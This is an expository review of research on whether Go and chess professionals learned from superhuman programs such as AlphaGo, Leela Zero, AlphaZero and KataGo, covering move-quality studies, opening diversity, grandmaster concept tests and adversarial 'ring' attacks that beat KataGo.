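Professionals could improve their first 20 moves through memorisation alone, but an improvement that lasts for 50 or 100 moves suggests that they also learned to judge unfamiliar positions better. Even so, a good memorised opening can make a player's decisions easier for some time afterwards. Choi and colleagues also found the largest gains when both players were young, which they see as further evidence of learning from programs. This result would also fit memorisation, because two players with similar preparation stay in familiar positions longer.

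Professionals could have improved later in the game even though the measured gap there did not change. A mistake lowers a player's winning probability more in a close game than in a decided one. If both players now open better, more games may still be close at move 120, and the same mistake would then lower the winning probability more than it used to.

Shin, Kim and Kim found almost no improvement in the 19 months between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero, and clear improvement afterwards. They conclude from this timing that players needed to see a program's reasoning as well as its moves. Choi and colleagues used the earlier release of Leela as their dividing line, but in their fitted trend the gain was only about 0.2 points the following spring and grew to about 1.3 by the end of 2019.

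Leela Zero shows a list of moves, probabilities and continuations, which may be too little to call "reasoning". Professionals could also use the program to analyze any position as often as they liked and test their own ideas. This might have helped them as much as seeing the program's "reasoning" did, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

South Korean men have to serve in the military for 18 to 24 months. Shin, Kim and Kim identified players who had no access to Go programs for at least six months while serving. Their play hardly changed after Leela Zero appeared. But they could also play in at most one tournament a month and had little time to study, so lack of practice may explain part of the difference between them and players who had access.

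Practicing against just any Go program was probably not enough for professionals to improve. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of a version of Crazy Stone, which was much weaker than the professionals.

### New corner patterns and less variety

Joseki are established sequences of moves, usually in a corner, that leave both players with a roughly even result. Professionals refined them over centuries, and students memorize them. Before 2016, for example, teachers warned against invading a corner very early at the point where the third lines cross, because the opponent gets a strong wall facing the rest of the board. Later versions of AlphaGo often played this invasion, and professionals soon followed.

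*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured how corner patterns changed, using about 15 million moves from 69,996 professional games played between 2003 and 2021. It defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the corner where play first developed, and found suitable patterns in 52,507 of the games.

Previously popular patterns quickly disappeared. The most common pattern after 2017 had almost never occurred before, but its share soon reached 18.7%. The combined share of the four most popular patterns, which had been between 8% and 13% of play for 15 years, rose to as much as 37%.

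The researchers also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of each pattern's squared share. The index for professional Go rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. That is the same loss of variety as going from 200 equally common patterns (200 × 0.005² = 0.005) to 20 (20 × 0.05² = 0.05).

The best players changed most. In 2021, the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns started by the top tenth of players, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. The researchers suggest that stronger players better understand a program's recommendations and how to continue afterwards. In their earlier study of move quality, the weakest professionals had improved slightly more than the strongest. The findings are compatible because weaker players had more mistakes to remove, while top players could adopt the new patterns more fully.

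Professionals also spent less time than before on these opening patterns and more on later moves, which is consistent with their having prepared the patterns at home.

An opponent's opening has therefore become easier to predict. In 2021, ten patterns covered two-thirds of what top players did in the first corner. But knowing these patterns mostly helps with local play, and is little help in predicting what a program will do after the pattern ends or when it will choose a rare pattern because of stones elsewhere on the board. A pattern's frequency also doesn't show whether players chose it in the right situations.

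### How often professionals choose the program's move

In the study by Shin and colleagues, 40% of the first 60 moves in professional games matched KataGo's choice. The games span 66 years before AlphaGo and only about five after it, so much of the agreement comes from players who never saw a strong program.

Choi and colleagues found that after 2017, the share of a game's first 30 moves that matched Leela Zero's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more among younger players than among older ones. Each player makes 15 of those moves, so this is roughly one extra matching move every two games. The difference was smaller when they counted any of the program's top three or top five choices, which they think is because players concentrate on learning the best move. Older players used programs too, so the comparison understates the full effect of exposure.

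Match rates can't realistically get close to 100%, because Go positions often have several good moves. For example, the empty board is symmetrical, so the same opening move is equally good in any of the four corners, but the program plays only one. If half of all positions had one clearly best move and the other half had three equally good ones, a person who knew the value of every move, but not how the program breaks ties, would match it in about 67% of positions (½ + ½ × ⅓).

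Strong programs also differ from each other. Unrelated chess engines chose the same move only about a third of the time in very shallow searches, and separately trained Go programs may not agree any more often. Cerioli and colleagues instead compared KataGo's and Leela Zero's estimates of who would end up controlling each empty point. In 50 positions from AlphaGo's games against professionals, the correlation between the two programs' estimates was mostly between 0.70 and 0.98. On a scale from −1 (certainly White's) to +1 (certainly Black's), the estimates typically differed by 0.15 to 0.35, or about 8 to 18 percentage points of probability.

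Even in the positions where they disagreed most, the two programs broadly agreed on which groups were safe and where the main borders lay. A professional might predict these judgments well but still be unable to predict the next move, because a small difference in evaluation can change which of several good moves a program ranks first.

### Tension on the board

Cerioli and colleagues looked for a broader resemblance between professionals and programs. They measured tension, their term for how much the unsettled parts of the board depend on each other. Players can treat each fight separately when tension is low, but a single move may affect several groups when it is high.

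To calculate it, they treat the board as a network of stone groups and contested areas:

1. KataGo estimates who will control each point.
2. The researchers place an extra stone on a random empty point and see how the estimates change for each group and area. They repeat this several times.
3. They link groups to each other and to contested areas. A link is stronger if both ends respond to the same extra stones and lie close together.
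4. They combine all the links into a single number.

The strength of a link between i and j is

w = e^(−d/L) × |average of ΔᵢΔⱼ| × √(EᵢEⱼ) / 19

Here d is the distance between them, and L is a length that shrinks as the board fills. Δ is the change in expected control after an extra stone. For two groups, E is larger when a group has few liberties and is easier to capture. For a group and a contested area, E grows with the group's liberties and the size of the area.

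The final number, the tension, is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. It grows when many strong links connect the same parts of the board. For example, if all links have strength 1, four groups that form two separate pairs have a tension of 1, while four groups that are all linked to each other have a tension of 3.

Cerioli and colleagues measured tension in games from major tournaments between 1980 and 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. They added up the average tension over the first 200 moves. This total was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. Around the middle of the game, Leela Zero's games had slightly more tension than those of recent professionals.

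AlphaGo can't have caused a rise that began eight years before its match with Lee. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise's start coincided with early programs such as Crazy Stone, which chose moves by random simulation. But these programs were far weaker than professionals, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement in opening play even after the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. Changes in fashion among professionals, or in the mix of tournaments in the sample, could also explain the early rise. The four-year periods are too long to date the turning point precisely.

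The later peak fits the other studies better because it coincides with the spread of strong programs. Cerioli and colleagues argue that general improvement can't explain the peak, because higher-ranked human players have less tension in their games than lower-ranked ones. This makes a change of style more likely, but it doesn't prove that programs caused the change.

### Similar style, different moves

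The researchers also checked whether professionals had picked up simpler habits. Compared with humans, programs in a mixed group of computer tournaments played farther from the previous move, closer to the edge, and less often in contact with enemy stones. After 2016, professionals moved slightly in the opposite direction on all three measures. Leela Zero was already close to human players on these measures.

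The mixed group is a poor model of superhuman play because it included programs of very different strengths. A mismatch in strength can itself raise tension. When Cerioli and colleagues had KataGo play a much weaker setting of itself, the games had far more tension than games between equal settings. Still, the comparison shows that professionals did not become more like these programs in every way, even as the tension in their games rose.

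Similar levels of tension are also weak evidence that one player can predict another. Amateurs of about 10 kyu, an intermediate rank, produce roughly as much tension as a program that plays random moves, which they can't predict. The amateurs' tension comes from crowded fights, while the program's comes from weak stones scattered over the board. Cerioli and colleagues separate these cases by also counting captured stones and measuring the distance between moves. By these measures, recent professionals are closer to strong programs than earlier ones were, mainly because their games contain more captures.

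But even this describes whole games, and many different moves can lead to similar totals. A professional who has learned that programs often leave groups unsettled and play elsewhere can describe that style correctly, but to predict the next move, the professional also needs to know which group can wait, which corner is worth the most and whether a fight favors Black or White. Knowing a program's style helps even less in predicting its failures. Professionals had been copying the programs' openings for about five years when researchers exposed a serious weakness in how KataGo evaluates certain encircled groups.

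Professionals also make more mistakes in the complicated positions that programs handle well. In games that are still balanced, their error rate rises steadily through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while the tournament programs' error rate seems to stay low.

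## Grandmasters tested on AlphaZero's choices, 2017 to 2025

In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Chess professionals had already worked with engines stronger than themselves for almost two decades, but people had written those engines' evaluations. The most direct test of whether experts can learn to name a superhuman system's moves used AlphaZero. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) gave four elite grandmasters positions to solve before and after showing them the program's choices.

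### What players took from AlphaZero's games

AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Players studied the games that DeepMind published, and a book, *Game Changer*, analysed the recurring ideas. These included advancing the rook's pawn (the one nearest the edge of the board) far up the side where the enemy king stood, and giving up material for more active pieces. According to the Chess.com article *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, AlphaZero's evaluation of material moved closer to Stockfish 8's during training and later moved away again.

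The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts* reports that Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero an inspiration for his transformation as a player. There is less evidence about other professionals. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) mentions anecdotal evidence that rook's pawn advances have become more frequent in top-level games. *Diversifying AI* (2023) cites a 2022 study by González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta for the finding that professionals changed their style after AlphaZero's match with Stockfish. Schut and colleagues write only that researchers have raised "preliminary questions" about whether players adopted AlphaZero's ideas. Bilalić and colleagues found no clear change in the top players' accuracy after neural-network engines arrived, though players can change their style without becoming more accurate.

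### Extracting concepts from the network

Schut and colleagues wanted to teach grandmasters ideas that AlphaZero uses and humans don't. They first had to find such ideas inside its neural network.

The network converts a chess position into long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. McGrath and colleagues had shown in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that many human chess concepts can be calculated from these numbers, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. For that, they needed positions in which they already knew whether the concept was present. Nobody can label positions for an unknown concept, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own preferences instead:

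1. They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which the network preferred a different move from an earlier version rated 75 Elo points lower.
2. They let AlphaZero search each position, and recorded the line of play it preferred and some lines it rated clearly worse.
3. They ran the positions along each line through the network and collected the activations.
4. They looked for a simple pattern in the activations that was stronger in the preferred line at every step.

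The pattern is a list of weights, v, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present. If z⁺ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those of a worse line, the calculation is

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping it small forces most weights to zero, so the concept depends on few activations. The problem is convex, so any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall, and a computer can find it efficiently. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the inequalities as written, so a useful solution also needs a minimum gap between their two sides.

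Suppose a layer has only three activations, and the preferred line differs from the worse line as follows:

| | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | 0 | +2 | −3 |
| After two moves | +1 | +2 | +1 |

If the required gap is 1, the best solution gives activation 2 a weight of 0.5 and the others zero. Activation 3 has the largest single difference, but the difference has opposite signs at the two steps. The layer that Schut and colleagues examined most closely has 16,384 activations, and they compared each preferred line with several worse ones.

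For plans meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. The method finds only concepts that a weighted sum can represent, and it assumes that a single concept explains each plan.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find concepts worth teaching, Schut and colleagues tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples. They chose a version that picked the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it to imitate the final version on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

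Students that trained on a concept's positions improved much more than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The benefit therefore did not come only from imitating a stronger player. But training on a concept's positions also helped students in random positions, so part of what they learned was more general than the concept.

The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations varied in. In one late layer, they found 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set's main directions separately, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the better fit. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

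"Novel" here means that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. A grandmaster may still know an idea that rarely appears in human games, perhaps because it is hard to use successfully. The filters also make the human test more favourable than a random sample of AlphaZero's moves would be, because they kept only concepts that a network had learned from examples.

### How the grandmasters were taught

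A post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names the four participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All were current or former world champions in some category. Schut and colleagues did not say which player got which scores.

Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, 13 in total, and no two grandmasters received the same set. The test had three phases, which the players completed at home:

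1. In two hours, the grandmaster solved four puzzles per concept, choosing a move and describing the reasons for it.
2. In one hour, the grandmaster studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. In another two hours, the grandmaster solved four new puzzles for each concept.

Schut and colleagues randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or last phase. They never named or explained the concepts or told the grandmasters which puzzles shared one, so the players had to work out each concept from the examples.

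An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), adds that a correct move with the wrong reasoning was marked wrong. The researchers did not remove puzzles in which another move was almost as good, so a grandmaster could also lose credit for a good move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | After |
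|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives only percentages. It lists the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16, but the 2025 version lists it as 7 of 15.

### How certain is the gain?

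All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose by 22 percentage points. Their answers are not independent, because puzzles for the same concept resemble each other and each grandmaster answered a dozen or more. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 40 points for the gain, while using the four grandmasters' individual gains gives about 1 to 45 points. With the 2023 figure for the fourth grandmaster, the second interval just includes zero.

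The first grandmaster accounts for five of the 11 additional correct answers. The other three together went from 13 correct out of 40 to 19 out of 39, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The fourth solved one more puzzle than before.

Schut and colleagues also report that the grandmasters solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error is too small to fit their other figures. They report that scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. With a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.3, which puts the average gain less than three standard errors above zero. In the most favourable case the gain is still statistically significant, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

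They describe the result as a proof of concept and say that only a larger study could support statistical conclusions.

### The bishop move to g5

In one puzzle, a grandmaster playing White chose 9.Be3, a natural move that brings the bishop out toward the centre. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5, two squares further along the same diagonal. Black can attack the bishop there with 9...h6, and when it retreats to e3, White has in effect given Black a free pawn move.

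AlphaZero's analysis shows why the free move can hurt Black:

1. After 10.Be3 O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4, White has won a pawn.
2. Black replies 12...Ng4. The knight's departure opens a line from Black's bishop to the white queen.
3. White lets the queen go and takes the knight with 13.hxg4. After 13...Bxd4 14.Bxd4, White has a knight and a bishop, nominally worth six points, for a queen worth nine.

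The small detour on move 9 decides whether a queen sacrifice four moves later works. White stands better if Black's pawn is on h6, because the black king is exposed, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four new ones afterwards. This is encouraging, but someone who learned nothing from the lesson and had a one-in-four chance of solving each puzzle would still solve at least two of the four new ones about 26% of the time.

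It is also hard to say what the grandmaster learned. Another puzzle for the same concept has a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2, which prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactical threats for long-term aims, often to improve piece placement, but concede that the connection between the two puzzles may not be obvious. They found links between this concept and known ones, such as gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these themes are too broad to lead a player to either move.

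### A concept that was not learned

The 2023 version also describes a concept that the participant did not learn, which involves valuing space above material. In two of the concept's puzzles, AlphaZero played the pawn advances 33.g4 and 18.a4. Grandmasters know that extra space can compensate for lost material, but a few examples may not teach them how much space is enough in a particular position.

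But the study can't show that this concept was harder than the one behind 9.Bg5. Suppose the lesson had raised the chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 47% for every concept. With four puzzles before and four after, chance alone would then produce a higher score for about eight of the 13 concepts, the same score for three and a lower score for two. Schut and colleagues found this same split, so the labels "learned" and "not learned" may reflect only luck.

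### Moves that players considered and rejected

In some puzzles, a grandmaster mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. Schut and colleagues counted these answers as wrong, but such answers differ from those of players who never thought of the move. A grandmaster who gave AlphaZero's move a 40% chance and another move 45% would get no credit, although the forecast would be much better than a guess. Asking for probabilities would have captured this partial knowledge.

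Schut and colleagues suggest that the ideas relevant to AlphaZero in a position differ from those relevant to humans. They note that AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and slowly moves its pieces to the other side. A player who thinks of this plan may still dismiss it because it gives Black time to defend.

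*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* offers the simpler explanation that grandmasters often know the concept and see it in the position, but miss a critical move in the variations. In the 9.Bg5 puzzle, for example, provoking a pawn move is a familiar idea, but a player who overlooks 13.hxg4 will conclude that White loses the queen for too little. If this is right, teaching concepts has limited value, because players would also need to calculate more like AlphaZero.

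Both explanations could be true in different puzzles. To tell them apart, researchers could show a grandmaster the critical variation and ask again for a move. A player who then chose AlphaZero's move had probably missed something when calculating, while one who still rejected it disagreed with the evaluation.

The players were also looking for the best move, not trying to predict AlphaZero's. A grandmaster might have suspected that AlphaZero would retreat the queen but still preferred the attack.

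### Did they learn the concepts or the test?

By the third phase, the grandmasters had seen AlphaZero's answers to a dozen or more puzzles. Many were surprising, so the players could have concluded that the natural move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the improvement, but think it less likely with elite players, who routinely look for hidden ideas.

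Experience may not offer much protection here, because distrusting the natural move is a sensible strategy in this test. Suppose a grandmaster has two candidate moves in every position, one natural and one strange. In the puzzles, AlphaZero chooses the natural move 25% of the time and the strange one 45%. In ordinary games, the figures are 60% and 10%. Switching from the natural move to the strange one would raise the grandmaster's rate of matching AlphaZero by 20 percentage points in the puzzles and lower it by 50 in ordinary games. The study included no ordinary positions, which would have exposed such a local heuristic.

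A control group could have helped show whether the grandmasters improved through real learning or through priming or practice. Schut and colleagues trained some student networks on random positions as a control, but had no control for the grandmasters. World champions are scarce, but the four in the study could have served as each other's controls. Each could have solved puzzles for a concept they had studied and for one that only another participant had studied. Equal improvement on both would have suggested priming or practice, while greater improvement on the studied concept would have suggested real learning.

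Using different puzzles before and after is less of a problem. It prevented the players from remembering the answers, and random assignment meant neither set was systematically easier. But with only four puzzles per concept in each set, one set could well have been easier by chance.

### What years of engine study were worth

In the first phase, the participants found AlphaZero's move in only 13 of 52 puzzles, although they ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players and had used engines for much of their careers. This result is better evidence about long exposure than their later improvement, which followed a one-hour lesson.

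One of the grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, had also worked with AlphaZero. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) contains his detailed assessments of how the program played under nine altered sets of chess rules. Because the scores are anonymous, they don't show whether this experience helped him, but the highest starting score was only 38%.

The choice of puzzles partly explains these low scores. In each puzzle position, a version of AlphaZero only 75 Elo points weaker had preferred a different move. By the Elo formula, that version would still score about 39% against the stronger one, and it was far better than any human. The student networks had also matched AlphaZero in less than 20% of the positions for their concepts, so 25% is not a poor result by comparison. The strict marking and the puzzles with a second good move lowered the scores further.

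The starting score of 25% shows that years of engine study had not given these grandmasters a reliable way to find AlphaZero's move in the puzzles, where it often departed from what strong players expect. The score doesn't measure how often they would predict AlphaZero's moves in a normal game, where many moves are easy. Engine study may still have helped them, since Schut and colleagues did not test equally strong players who had never used engines, and hardly any were left by the 2020s.

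### Other versions, later dates and bad moves

Schut and colleagues chose puzzles in which two closely related versions of AlphaZero initially ranked different moves first, which also limits what a correct answer means. A grandmaster who learned to name the stronger version's choice might be wrong about the weaker version's choice in the same position, though the two versions could still choose the same move after a search. Nobody tested the players on another engine, such as Leela Chess Zero, or asked them to solve more puzzles months later.

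Other researchers could run a larger follow-up without AlphaZero, which DeepMind has kept private. Schut and colleagues withheld the individual answers to protect the players' privacy, but they published all the puzzles. A follow-up could give the puzzles to dozens of grandmasters, add a control group, and compare the answers with the choices of several engines.

Schut and colleagues counted AlphaZero's move as the correct solution to every puzzle, so a grandmaster could get a perfect score without knowing any kind of position in which AlphaZero plays badly. Researchers would need different puzzles to test whether experts can predict an engine's mistakes.

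## Go program failures that years of study did not reveal, 2022 to 2026

By 2022, Go professionals had studied with programs stronger than themselves for about five years. They and the programs' developers knew of several kinds of position that the programs misjudged. Late that year, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) described a failure that let a program too weak to beat most amateurs win almost every game against KataGo.

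### Weaknesses that people already knew

Beginners learn to read a ladder, in which one player chases a few enemy stones diagonally across the board. Each side has only one sensible move at every step, but the chase can last dozens of moves, and its result depends on stones far away. Programs often misjudged ladders even when they searched thousands of positions. In the forum discussion *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a contributor mentions specialists who could force Leela Zero into bad ladders. David Wu, KataGo's developer, added a hand-written routine that reads ladders for the network.

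Programs also had trouble with the Flying Dagger, an extremely complicated joseki named after the professional Mi Yuting. Some variations require unusual moves, so Wu added a large collection of them to KataGo's training. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues later trained a new program without this collection. The professional Ryan Li played the Flying Dagger against it, took a substantial early lead and won. He agreed to avoid the joseki in a second game and lost. The weakness had reappeared in a program Li had not studied, though Tseng and colleagues do not say whether he chose the joseki because of that weakness.

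Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, may be the hardest Go problem ever composed. Huge groups of stones race to capture each other, and an early choice can matter 100 moves later. People had analysed the problem long enough to see that programs missed the key moves, and Thomas Redecker, who co-wrote one analysis, publicised these failures. According to the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, KataGo then trained for a week with about 70% of its practice games starting from the problem. It rediscovered most of the surprising human moves and suggested three new ones. Black wins by three points in the best known human solution, but White wins by one or two in KataGo's.

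The same post warned that programs were weak in large-scale fights and in certain unusual shapes, even in ordinary games. The warning described the kind of failure Wang and colleagues later found well, but it was too general for a player to use it to cause one.

In each of these cases, people could work out the right answer without trusting the program, and computers can sometimes do this too. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used a solver that plays certain endgames perfectly. KataGo started from winning positions in one set of these endgames and kept the win in only 90.8% of them. In one puzzle, it did not find the only winning move even after more than 200,000 visits (search steps that each typically examine one new position).

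### An earlier attack based on the scoring rules

Wang and colleagues looked for failures by training an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker started with random moves and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network for its likely reply in any position but had no access to the network's internal numbers. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

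The first successful attacker relied on a scoring rule. When two people finish a game, they normally agree which stones are dead and remove them. The computer rules in these games instead counted every stone left on the board as alive. The attacker secured one corner and scattered a few hopeless stones through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo evaluated its position as winning and passed. The attacker passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo lost most of its points because the scattered stones counted as alive.

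This attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, but it stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions per move. A simple ban on passing too early also defeated it completely. According to *Champion Model Is No Go*, a novice who beat the attacker could not beat KataGo by copying the attacker's method.

### A ring of stones that looks safe

When Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against a version of KataGo with the ban on passing, it learned to capture a group that loops back on itself. The position has three layers:

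- In the middle is a small group of the attacker's stones, which seems to be dead because it cannot escape.
- Around it is a closed ring of KataGo's stones.
- Around the ring are more of the attacker's stones.

KataGo can usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. If KataGo plays elsewhere for too long, the attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures it.

In a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10, because the attacker opened so badly. At move 20 the attacker began to build a small group, and from move 74 it slowly surrounded the ring of KataGo's stones around that group. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189. Wang and colleagues think someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the right move. In most of the games KataGo lost, its estimate stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture,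 often until one move before.

Wu suggests in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo counts the ring's liberties more than once. Its network passes information from each point of the board to the neighbouring points, layer by layer. In a line of connected stones with five liberties, the network can add each stone's liberties to a running total, which stops at five at the end of the line. A ring has no end, so the count can go around again and reach 10 or 15, which makes the ring look much safer than it is.

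This shortcut would give the right answer in more than 99.9% of ordinary games, so training would do little to correct it. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right. The explanation fits the finding that changing a single stone to break the ring often corrects KataGo's evaluation, even when the change doesn't affect who is winning.

The details of this explanation may still be wrong. The program that lost to Li was a transformer, a type of network that can compare distant points directly. In one position on a small board, Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When Tseng and colleagues swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. Passing information between neighbours therefore can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect self-play is responsible, because a program that only plays itself may never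 learn to punish a mistake that both sides make.

### Win rates and search

Searching more positions made KataGo harder to beat, but it remained vulnerable at every search setting Wang and colleagues tried. They estimate that the 2022 version was already superhuman at about 128 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
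| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The researchers also took five games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and gave it a billion visits at its last chance to win each one. It still chose a losing move in all five.

The attacker played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level. Over about a million training games, it learned to beat KataGo by creating positions that KataGo evaluated incorrectly. This training took roughly 14% as much computing as KataGo's own.

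### Pelrine's games

People could learn the method from far fewer games. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was the strongest then available on KGS. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 visits per move.

The method consists of a plan rather than a memorised sequence:

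1. Place a small group where the program is likely to surround it.
2. Let the program complete the ring.
3. Surround the ring from outside.
4. Make the capture certain before the program's search finds the danger.
5. Hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

Pelrine won even after giving JBXKata005 nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

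The plan also worked on programs that the attacker had not trained against. The attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, because it had learned to predict KataGo's replies and was often wrong about the other programs' moves. Pelrine could adapt the plan to the opponent. Other people have since used it against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

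Knowing what the position looked like was not always enough to beat KataGo. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one player described getting KataGo to give up a large group but still losing, because the player's position on the rest of the board was too bad. The discussion also includes a report of a win, but against a version that searched only 50 positions per move.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

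In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with these rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 a new version searching 1,600 visits per move had won all 400 of its games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues continued the contest and tried two repairs of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the latest KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a transformer. The table shows how often a newly trained attacker beat each version.

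| Version under attack | About 4,000 visits | About 65,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (at 100,000) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer | – | 78% |

Each version of KataGo faced a different attacker, so the rising figures do not show that it became easier to beat. The repairs did make attacks require more computing. Against the unrepaired 2022 version, an attacker trained from scratch reached a win rate of 65% at 4,096 visits after about 750 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Against the May 2023 version, an attacker already trained in the method needed another 1,155 days to reach 47%.

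In the nine-round experiment, KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games against each attacker it trained against when it used 256 visits of search, but it did not learn to handle rings in general. The next attacker changed the ring's size, its position or the stones inside it, and started winning again. People find all these variants about equally easy to defend against.

Tseng and colleagues also found a failure that involves no ring. An attacker set up positions in which KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones. KataGo would normally have taken a stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented this, and one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but rarely worked at much higher visit counts.

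The May 2024 version is the latest one they tested. KataGo was still being trained as of version 1.16.5, according to its release notes, and by mid-2026 it also supported transformer networks. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a newer version, so it is unclear how vulnerable KataGo is now. Shin Jin-seo's wins against it in July 2026 did not rely on rings.

### Finding, using and correcting a failure

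Pelrine tried several of the later attacks by hand. Pelrine beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on the third attempt by making the ring larger. Another variant took more than 20 attempts at only 512 visits, and succeeded after Pelrine added a second threat elsewhere, which the attacking program had not used. The gift attack worked when KataGo did not search, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. Pelrine understood why KataGo went wrong in that attack, but could not control the whole board precisely enough to cause the error.

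Correcting the mistake is much easier than exploiting it. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur would find the right defensive move virtually every time. But their definition of robustness by human standards relies on an all-knowing observer to choose when the person takes over. Without that observer, the person would have to anticipate the failure or play better than KataGo throughout the game. KataGo's own estimate of its winning chances would not help, because it usually shows a near-certain win when the person should step in.

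### Why daily study did not reveal it

Some people had noticed part of the problem before 2022. Wu, posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, writes that people had discovered a few years earlier that programs misjudged the "two-headed dragon", a group that forms a large ring. He had tested Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo himself and found the same problem. According to Wu, the new development was a program that deliberately played for such positions.

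No professional seems to have described the weakness earlier. Wang and colleagues did not know of it until their attacker used it, and they knew of nobody who had exploited it before. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, since a professional may have noticed an odd evaluation without publishing it.

Professionals can also reply that they had no reason to look for the ring. They used KataGo to prepare for human opponents, who do not build rings on purpose. Chess masters had looked for faults in chess programs because they had to play against those programs. If a group of Go professionals had spent a year trying to beat KataGo, they might have found the ring too, so the episode does not show that experts could not have found it.

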